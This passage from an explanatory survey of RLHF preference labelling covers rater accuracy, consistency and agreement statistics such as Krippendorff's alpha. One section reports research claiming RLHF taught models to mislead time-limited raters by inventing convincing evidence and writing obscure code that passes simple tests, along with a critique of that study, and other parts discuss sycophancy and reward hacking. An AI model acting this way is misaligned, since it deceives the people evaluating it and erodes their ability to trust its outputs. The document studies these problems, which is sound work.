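The crowd found the most errors in the cautious responses, while the researchers found the most in the authoritative ones. In authoritative responses, the crowd found errors at only 9% of the researchers' rate. As in the trivia games, people seem to have trusted confident wording more, even though these raters' job was to find mistakes.

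The researchers' figures are based on only about 60 responses per row, and the researchers were checking their own hypothesis. The crowd figures also combine several raters' votes, which can discard an error that only one person spotted. Raters probably also missed errors because they had little time to check. The instructions told them to use Google or Wikipedia, but they were paid £0.60 per pair and their median earnings were over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven types of error.

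### Training a model against time-limited raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to spot. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

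Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a different reward model for each. One reward model learned from general preference votes on Chatbot Arena, and the other from human judgements of similar answers and arguments.

| Setting | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted as right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
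| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any setting. In the second row, raters were wrong more often than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540), so lack of effort does not explain this. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the simple tests raters tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

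In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task well. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum post about the critique, reports that Wen has defended the setup as realistic, but disagrees with Wen. The programming experiment was also unusual because its reward came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem, with no human labels.

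The increases in the table are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The "before" figures are more useful because they do not depend on the disputed training. Raters accepted 41% to 47% of wrong answers with three minutes per question, and about 30% of wrong programs with ten minutes per program. They judged one output at a time, so these figures measure how often raters miss errors, not how often they would choose the worse of two responses.

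### Errors that raters notice and forgive

It's harder to show that raters see an error and choose the response anyway. Sharma and colleagues searched 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset for signs that raters value things besides accuracy. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of responses on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

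Whether such labels are the main source of sycophancy in trained models is a separate question. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most of it was present before preference training, while *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models rarely gave in to a user's objections before any post-training.

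Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group of raters to score responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. When other raters checked for errors before giving an overall score, almost every type of error correlated more strongly with the score, so the first group probably missed at least some of the errors rather than forgiving them.

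Raters can also choose by style when accuracy doesn't separate two responses. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed with a human's and an AI's comments on individual sentences about equally often, but 43.9% preferred the AI's set of comments overall and 23.4% preferred the human's. The researchers attribute the gap to style and structure. Neither set was clearly wrong, so the result doesn't show that raters would give up accuracy for better style or structure.

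### Do expertise, practice and more time help?

Crowd workers can disagree sharply with experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares the two groups' ratings of summaries, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what would be expected by chance. For the consistency of the summaries, the crowd's agreement with the experts was −0.35, while an LLM judge's was 0.65. The crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion, but the experts' varied by criterion, which suggests that the crowd workers were scoring their general impression of each summary.

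Experts make mistakes too. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) reports that an earlier project, TRUE, re-examined 80 examples where its three best automatic checkers all disagreed with the human label. The human label was wrong in 35 of them. These were the examples most likely to be mislabeled, so the error rate for the whole dataset would be much lower.

Reviewing their own work helps raters find errors they missed, and practice may help too. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters who reviewed their own earlier assessments of translations marked more errors the second time. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online workers to research whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. Individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round with the same pool of workers. The researchers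 attribute the gain to practice, although some of it could have come from weaker raters dropping out.

### Evidence, verdicts and AI critiques

Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web. Its overall accuracy was 87.7%, higher than the raters', but the raters were more accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. The researchers used these sentences to test different kinds of help.

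Showing raters only the search results and selected quotations worked best. When the AI had judged a sentence correctly, this raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it had judged wrongly, their accuracy was 64.0%, against 61.5% without help, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing raters one AI argument for the sentence's accuracy and one against it neither helped nor harmed them.

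In the later round, when raters had more experience, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and raters who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those who worked alone. Jain and colleagues had earlier achieved their best accuracy, 91.3%, by using the AI's verdict when it was confident and the majority vote of raters who saw quotations when it was not.

A larger study suggests that AI help can make raters worse at correcting the AI's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, including fact checks and decisions about whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Groups of three raters voted on each answer. One form of help offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, and the other divided the question into parts and filled in those where the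 AI's confidence was high.

| Measure | No help | Candidate answers | Question divided into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

The changes in the first row are small, despite the large loss in the other two, because raters with help did better on questions that the AI got right, which roughly made up for their lower accuracy on the others. Offering alternative answers didn't prevent the loss. On one dataset about deception, when the AI's first candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list chose the right one, even though the order was random. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not prove that the help caused the change. Still, if assisted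 raters repeat the AI's mistakes, their labels add little to what the developer could have got from the AI alone.

AI-written critiques have similar limits. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier finding that CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in other models' work, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, an AI research conference. Survey respondents rated AI-written reviews as better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but also as somewhat more likely to contain errors. A rater who uses an AI-written critique therefore has to check it as well as the response.

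### Telling raters what matters most

Giving raters evidence helps little if they have already seen the error and don't think it matters. In that case, the instructions need to rank the criteria by importance. A detailed scoring guide can make judgements worse. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers created responses of known relative quality and asked people either to compare them or to score them with expert-written rubrics. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics.

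A project can put correctness first and still use pairwise comparisons. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a protocol in which raters see a reference answer beside the two responses, which makes errors easier to see. Raters may consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses are otherwise tied, and they can mark both as bad. However, somebody has to know the right answer in advance, which rules out many of the open-ended questions people ask chatbots.

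## Would the same rater make the same choice again?

A rater who sees the same two responses twice, a few days apart, may choose differently the second time. Suppose a rater has a favourite in every pair but picks it only 80% of the time, because they are tired or a different sentence catches their eye. If they judge a pair twice, they pick the favourite both times with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the other response both times with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Their two labels match 68% of the time. For a rater who picks their favourite with probability $p$, the rate is

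$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Inconsistent choices limit how far raters can agree with each other. If their lapses are independent, a second rater who has the same favourites and picks them equally often, 80% of the time, would also match the first rater 68% of the time. Any difference in taste would lower that figure. Agreement of 68% could therefore come from two raters with identical tastes who choose inconsistently, or from two who always choose consistently but have different favourites in 32% of pairs. Researchers need repeated comparisons to distinguish the two cases.

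Unsteady choices also limit how accurately a reward model can predict labels. Even a model that always picked this rater's favourite would match only 80% of their labels. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted raters' choices correctly about 70% of the time, and unstable labels may explain some of the errors.

### A repeat test after three days

Ghafouri and colleagues note that raters seldom judge the same response twice in the most widely used preference datasets. An exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember personal details. Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their memories and one without. They could rate either response much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing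 their earlier choices.

| First choice | Preferred the same response three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Someone who clicked at random among the five options would pick the same side 40% of the time, so 68% is well above chance. But with only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 78%, and the gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. The reported figures also don't separate participants who switched to the other response from those who moved to "about the same", which is a milder change.

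The researchers responded by evaluating their reward model on just the "much better" labels, which left only 291 of the 673 pairs with a stated preference. About a quarter of the strong preferences in the repeat test also didn't recur.

These raters were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had picked pairs in which memory made a substantial difference. Both should have made choosing easier. But how much a chatbot should draw on personal details is a matter of taste, and raters may choose more consistently when one response is plainly wrong.

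In a much larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 participants in the analysis completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants gave something other than their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when almost everything favoured one patient. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, any two of their answers match 68% of the time, so the least stable kidney choices were roughly as repeatable as the choices in the memory study. Everyone in the analysis had passed every attention check, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency.

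### Four explanations for an unstable answer

Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' answers into four types, which differ in how much they reveal about what the rater wants. One type, the non-attitude, is a concept from survey research, where people often answer questions they have no opinion about, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

| Type of answer | What happens | Test that points to it | Suggested treatment |
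|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Show the same item again later; the answers vary widely | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask the same thing in different words; the answer changes | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the response, misuses the scale or takes a shortcut | Swap the order of the responses, or look for high scores on obvious failures | Fix the task or screen raters |
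| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be settled | The answer survives the other tests and fits the rater's answers to related questions | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater picks response A in 75% of contexts because two sensible considerations compete, a developer can reasonably train on this as a weak preference. But if the rater has no view at all, collecting more of their answers won't reveal one. These tests can't detect a rater who consistently applies an unusual meaning of "helpful", because that rater gives the same answer every time.

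### Repeated responses in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for instability in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. They compared the scores that the same person gave on near-identical prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the two responses were not identical in about half of the 136 pairs, and a rater can reasonably give different scores to different responses.

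The researchers then kept only the cases where the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. This left 44, which they read and classified by hand.

| Classification | Cases | Example of a response | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
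| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that repeats the prompt word for word | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

All 44 cases come from the same test, a repeated item, which could not separate the four types on its own. The researchers separated them by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classified a large change in score there as a non-attitude and a similar change on a political topic as a constructed preference. But a rater might have had a reason for the low score on "Hello", such as having just seen a better greeting from another model.

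We also can't tell from the 44 cases how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. All 25 non-attitudes involved pleasantries or factual questions. The researchers worry most about value-laden judgements, but they classified none of the unstable answers on those topics as non-attitudes.

### Harm ratings in PluriHarms

The second dataset is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). They did not compare responses, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference labels.

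No rater saw the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged three of them to be equivalent. Ratings of the equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the request.

A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and those decisions are debatable. The average rating for the reactor prompts fell from 79.6 to 64.7 between the two versions. One version mentioned ignoring alarms and the other maximising power output, so raters may have seen a real difference in intent. For a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart.

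To see whether inconsistent raters change the overall result, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a measure that covered all the prompts. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

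A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers averaged each rater's ratios and split the raters at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average.

Finally, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They compared the labels from all raters with those from each half, and report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

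The detailed results don't match this figure. When the researchers used only the more consistent half of the raters, 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) changed. Another 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. Together that makes 28 labels, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from, but the 11 didn't change because inconsistent raters were removed. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

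Even 11.3% is hard to interpret, because removing a random half of the raters would also flip some labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many. Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, with 64% in the middle of the planned range of harm, so many average ratings were probably close enough to 50 for a small shift to change the label.

### Does filtering remove legitimate views?

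The inconsistency ratio can penalise a rater for distinguishing between mild and serious cases. Suppose five privacy prompts range from mildly to extremely harmful. A strict rater scores them 80, 90, 95, 100 and 100 (variance 56), while a lenient rater scores them 10, 20, 50, 90 and 100 (variance 1,304). If random sets of five scores have an average variance of 1,000 for both raters, their ratios are 0.06 and 1.30. The filter would keep the strict rater and could remove the lenient one, even if both would repeat their own scores exactly the next day.

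This could explain at least part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the link as a sign that unstable judgements bias the data towards leniency. It could equally mean that their measure counts a lenient but discriminating view as unstable. Repeating the same prompts would distinguish between the two explanations, but PluriHarms contains no repeats.

The filter doesn't seem to single out a demographic group. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, though demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio. But a filter can still remove a view held by people in every group. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may discard valid answers, and leave open whether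 it produces a better reward model. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues more broadly for keeping variation in labels, because two or more labels can be plausible for the same item.

A real repeat test is fairer, but a changed answer isn't always an error. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics over time, while others varied in no clear direction. The first group may have settled on a considered rule, or got tired and simplified the task. Someone who has thought about a hard question for a week may have good reason to change their answer, and a developer who discards their labels as unreliable loses the more considered answer along with the earlier one.

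High consistency doesn't guarantee quality. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), a language model scored parts of 50 research papers more consistently between rounds than the human raters did. The researchers caution that a model can repeat the same bias every time.

For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. Repeating 5% of a \$5,000 project would cost \$250. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone clicking at random but not to rank ordinary raters. If a rater would make the same choice again 80% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 20 repeats will typically be off by about nine percentage points.

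### Careless votes on a public leaderboard

Some labels are unstable because raters don't try. Visitors to Chatbot Arena get free access to models and have little reason to vote carefully. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) simulated careless voting in a public set of 55,000 votes covering 64 models. The simulation treated the existing votes as correct, replaced 10% of them with random ones and recalculated the rankings of three models. Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st.

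These votes pull every win rate towards 50%, as do the random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for. A model that would otherwise win 60% of its comparisons would win 59%. This narrows the gaps between models but shouldn't systematically reverse them. The changes in rank probably reflect luck among models with similar scores, and the three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes. Chatbot Arena had collected about two million votes by October 2024, so purely random voting would probably disturb its full rankings less, though nobody knows what share of its voters are careless.

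These votes are hard to find because a random vote between two similar responses looks just like an honest one. When the same researchers gave four motivated computer science students unlimited time to assess responses to open-ended questions, the students agreed little more than they would have by chance. A developer who removed raters for disagreeing would therefore lose careful raters too.

How careful raters are also varies with the task. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), some raters reported skimming long responses and using shortcuts to decide which was better. The same person might therefore judge short answers more carefully than long ones.

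### Estimating attentiveness from a user's choices

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find careless users without repeating any comparisons. They show each user responses from two models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should pick the stronger model more often, while a careless one picks either equally often. If fully attentive users pick the stronger model with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$, between 0 and 1, picks it with probability

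$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $\mu = 0.74$, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user with attentiveness $\eta = 0.2$ would pick it in about 27. An algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users. It then estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices, revises the guess to fit those estimates, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

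Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to make the attentive choices. They removed the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained a language model on the remaining labels. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the mix of users. Filtering made no difference when both responses came from the same model, because even attentive users then split evenly.

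The method can mistake differences in users' questions or preferences for differences in attentiveness. Someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if that model should win on only 60% of their questions, or have an attentiveness of 0.2, if it should win on all of them. Cai and Li avoid this ambiguity by assuming that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone. A user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would also look careless, because the formula assumes that attentive people pick the stronger model at least half the time.

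### Could strain shift many raters together?

Carelessness mostly adds label noise, but strain could bias labels systematically. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that raters under sustained strain, for example from distressing material and heavy workloads, come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation and postpone advice. This bias would come and go with working conditions, and raters working for the same contractor under the same conditions could shift together.

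Suppose that 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more validating response. Raters overall then choose that response 3 points more often (0.2 × 15). If the two responses are otherwise evenly matched, its share rises from 50% to 53%, a log-odds margin of about 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift.

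Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If raters work in groups of $n$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between choices within a group, the effective number of independent raters is the actual number divided by

$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

If 1,000 raters are in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters (1,000 divided by 20.9). All of these values are illustrative.

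Nobody has tested the hypothesis on preference data. The public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it doesn't show whether the same workers also compare chatbot responses. The proposed pilot study would check only whether researchers can reliably measure the predicted style in models' responses. Researchers would need individual rating histories, which companies keep private, to find out whether raters' preferences change as they see more distressing material.

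A loosely related study, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), measured how far raters agreed about the sentiment of tweets, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.98 when raters labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.33 lower when they labelled it more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that academic pressure led raters to spread out their work in later batches. Temporary conditions may have affected the labels, but raters who worked within the same minute may also have been sitting together and talking.

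An ordinary repeat test could miss the effect of strain, because a rater under the same strain on both days may make the same choice twice. A better test would give raters the same pairs after a run of distressing prompts and after a run of neutral ones, in random order, and check whether their choices move in the same direction.

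## How is agreement between raters measured, and what does Krippendorff's alpha show?

A repeat test shows whether one rater would make the same choice again. Most projects instead report how often different raters make the same choice. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, calls one rater's consistency stability and agreement between raters replicability.

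The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of comparisons in which two raters give the same label. Raters sometimes agree by chance, though, and how often depends on the task. Two people who toss coins to choose between A and B agree 50% of the time. If both choose at random but pick A nine times in ten, they agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they choose at random among six equally likely grades, they agree 17% of the time. Agreement of 60% can therefore be poor in one project and impressive in another. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that 0% has no useful meaning on this scale, because raters would have to disagree about every item to score it, and people working independently hardly ever do.

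### Building alpha from a table of votes

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters judge the same ten pairs of responses. They both choose A in five pairs, both choose B in three, and disagree on two.

The calculation starts with pairable values, which are votes on comparisons that at least one other rater also voted on. All 20 votes here are pairable. They go into a coincidence table, which counts every comparison twice, once from each rater's side. The five AA comparisons add ten to the AA cell, and the two splits together add two to each mixed cell.

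| | A | B | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **B** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total votes** | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Observed disagreement, $D_o$, is the share of the table in the mixed cells: 4/20, or 0.20. Expected disagreement, $D_e$, is the chance that two votes drawn at random from the 20 would differ. The first is A and the second B with probability 12/20 × 8/19, and the reverse order is equally likely, which gives 0.505 in total. Then

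$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} = 1 - \frac{0.20}{0.505} = 0.60$$

When there are only two options, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, shortens this to

$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\frac{o_{AB}}{n_A\, n_B}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairable votes, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the votes for each option, and $o_{AB}$ is the number in one mixed cell. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement. An alpha of 0 means that the raters agreed no more than if somebody had shuffled their votes among the comparisons, and a negative value means that they agreed less than that.

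### The same 80%, a very different alpha

Now suppose that the two raters both choose A in eight pairs and split on the other two. They still agree 80% of the time, but there are now 18 votes for A and only 2 for B, so

$$\alpha = 1 - 19 \times \frac{2}{18 \times 2} = -0.06$$

Shuffling the votes shows why. On average, the two B votes land on the same comparison in one shuffle out of 19, which produces no disagreements. In the other 18, they land on different comparisons and produce two. Shuffling therefore produces an average of 1.89 disagreements, and these raters had 2. Whenever one of them chose B, the other chose A, so the data give no evidence that they can recognise a pair in which B is better. In the first set, they agreed that B was better in three pairs.

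If A really was better in nearly every pair, careful raters would produce much the same table, so this doesn't prove that the raters are bad. *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) treats this as a shortage of information, because labels that hardly vary give little evidence of how reliable the raters are. Alpha is also very unstable here. If both raters had chosen B in one of the eight pairs where they both chose A, they would still have agreed 80% of the time, but alpha would have been 0.41.

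### When one model nearly always wins

When a project compares a strong model with a weak one, most labels often favor the strong one, and alpha then depends heavily on what "A" and "B" stand for. Suppose A is the strong model in the second set above. Alpha is −0.06 because the raters never agreed that the weak model did better on any pair.

Suppose the researcher had instead recorded whether each rater chose the left or the right response, with the strong model on the left in half of the pairs. The same choices could then give four pairs where both raters chose left, four where both chose right, and two where they disagreed. Each side would have ten votes, and alpha would be 1 − 19 × 2/100, or 0.62.

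Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.62 shows that the raters agreed on which response was better far more often than they would have by chance. The −0.06 shows that they did not agree on which of the weak model's responses were better than the strong model's. A developer who only wants to know which model is better can accept that disagreement, but it makes the labels a poor guide to what the weak model does well. A published alpha for preference labels is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which coding they used and how many votes each option received.

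### Missing votes and degrees of disagreement

Preference projects rarely have every rater judge every pair. Alpha allows for this by weighting comparisons by the number of votes they received. For example, the first set of ten could be extended with an eleventh comparison, which gets votes of A, A and B from three raters, and a twelfth, which gets a single vote for B. The single vote doesn't count because there is no other vote to compare it with. The three votes on the eleventh form six ordered pairs (two AA, two AB and two BA), and Krippendorff divides each pair's count by the number of votes minus one, here two. The eleventh comparison therefore adds 1 each to the AA, AB and BA cells, a total of 3 for its three votes. Alpha for the enlarged set is 1 − 22 × 3/(14 × 9), or 0.48.

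Graded labels need one more ingredient. So far every disagreement has counted equally, which suits nominal labels, meaning categories with no order. If raters can say "much better" or "slightly better", a disagreement between neighbouring grades should matter less than one between opposite ends. The general formula multiplies each disagreement between grades $c$ and $k$ by a squared distance, $\delta_{ck}^2$:

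$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\frac{\sum_{c<k} o_{ck}\,\delta_{ck}^2}{\sum_{c<k} n_c\, n_k\,\delta_{ck}^2}$$

For ordinal labels, which have an order but no fixed spacing, the distance between grades $c$ and $k$ is the number of votes for grades $c$ through $k$, minus half the combined votes for $c$ and $k$. Suppose raters cast 8 votes for A, 4 for a tie and 8 for B. The distance from A to a tie is 12 − 6 = 6, and from A to B it is 20 − 8 = 12. Alpha squares these distances, so a disagreement between A and B counts four times as much as one between A and a tie.

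The choice of distance between ratings can change alpha considerably. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated 40 newspaper articles on how competitive each made a political candidate seem, from sure loser to likely winner. The ordinal alpha was 0.76. Treating the same ratings as unordered categories lowered it to 0.48, because most disagreements were between neighbouring grades, and the unordered version counts those as heavily as any other disagreement.

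For interval labels, which have a fixed spacing, Krippendorff's alpha penalises disagreement by the squared difference between the two numbers. On the scale from −3 to 3 that Nvidia used for HelpSteer2-Preference, votes of −1 and 1 are two points apart, and so are votes of 1 and 3. The first two raters disagree about which response is better, while the second two disagree only about how much better it is. Alpha penalises both disagreements equally, although most reward models learn only from which response won.

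### Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa

Kappa, a related coefficient, starts from agreement instead of disagreement. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Cohen's kappa is for two raters and calculates $P_e$ from how often each of them used each label. Fleiss' kappa allows more raters and calculates $P_e$ from all their votes pooled together, as alpha does. With two options and no missing votes, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small-sample correction that disappears as the data grow. The table shows all three measures for the two sets of ten comparisons.

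| Measure | 5 AA, 3 BB, 2 split | 8 AA, 2 split |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa, one split in each direction | 0.58 | −0.11 |
| Cohen's kappa, both splits in the same direction | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.58 | −0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | −0.06 |

The two rows for Cohen's kappa show why Hayes and Krippendorff reject it as a measure of reliability. Kappa rises when both splits go in the same direction, for example because one rater favours A more than the other does. Such a systematic difference between raters shouldn't raise a measure of reliability. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend alpha as the standard for all such work. Krippendorff invented alpha, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but the arithmetic supports their objection to kappa.

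Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa when everyone has judged every item, and alpha when some ratings are missing. Researchers also often use weighted kappa for preference datasets, because it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Quadratic weights grow with the square of the distance between two ratings, much as they do in the interval version of alpha.

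### Do the 0.667 and 0.8 thresholds suit matters of taste?

Researchers often judge these coefficients against two thresholds. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* gives Krippendorff's 2019 advice that researchers should aim for an alpha of 1, reject data with an alpha below 0.667, and in most cases treat 0.8 or above as reliable. It adds that the right cut-off depends on how valid the results need to be.

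The thresholds come from content analysis, in which researchers code texts by written rules and then look for relationships between the codes. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 rule to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that correlations between hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is below that level. Computational linguists later applied the same threshold to kappa and to training data, which they use differently from the way content analysts use coded texts.

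Even in content analysis, whether an alpha is high enough depends on the minimum a project sets. For the newspaper ratings above, Hayes and Krippendorff repeatedly resampled the data to see how far alpha might vary by chance, and found a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.81. There was about a 1% chance that the true value was below 0.7 and a 95% chance that it was below 0.8, so the ratings were reliable enough for a project that needs 0.7 but not for one that needs 0.8.

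Preference labels face a more basic difficulty, which follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that all raters have the same tastes, choose independently, and pick the higher-scoring response with probability $p$. Two raters then agree at the same rate as one rater in a repeat test, $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If the better response is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the labels record the side, expected disagreement is one half. In a large dataset, alpha is then

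$$\alpha = (2p-1)^2$$

| Margin between the responses | Chance of picking the better one | Two raters agree | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 0.82 |

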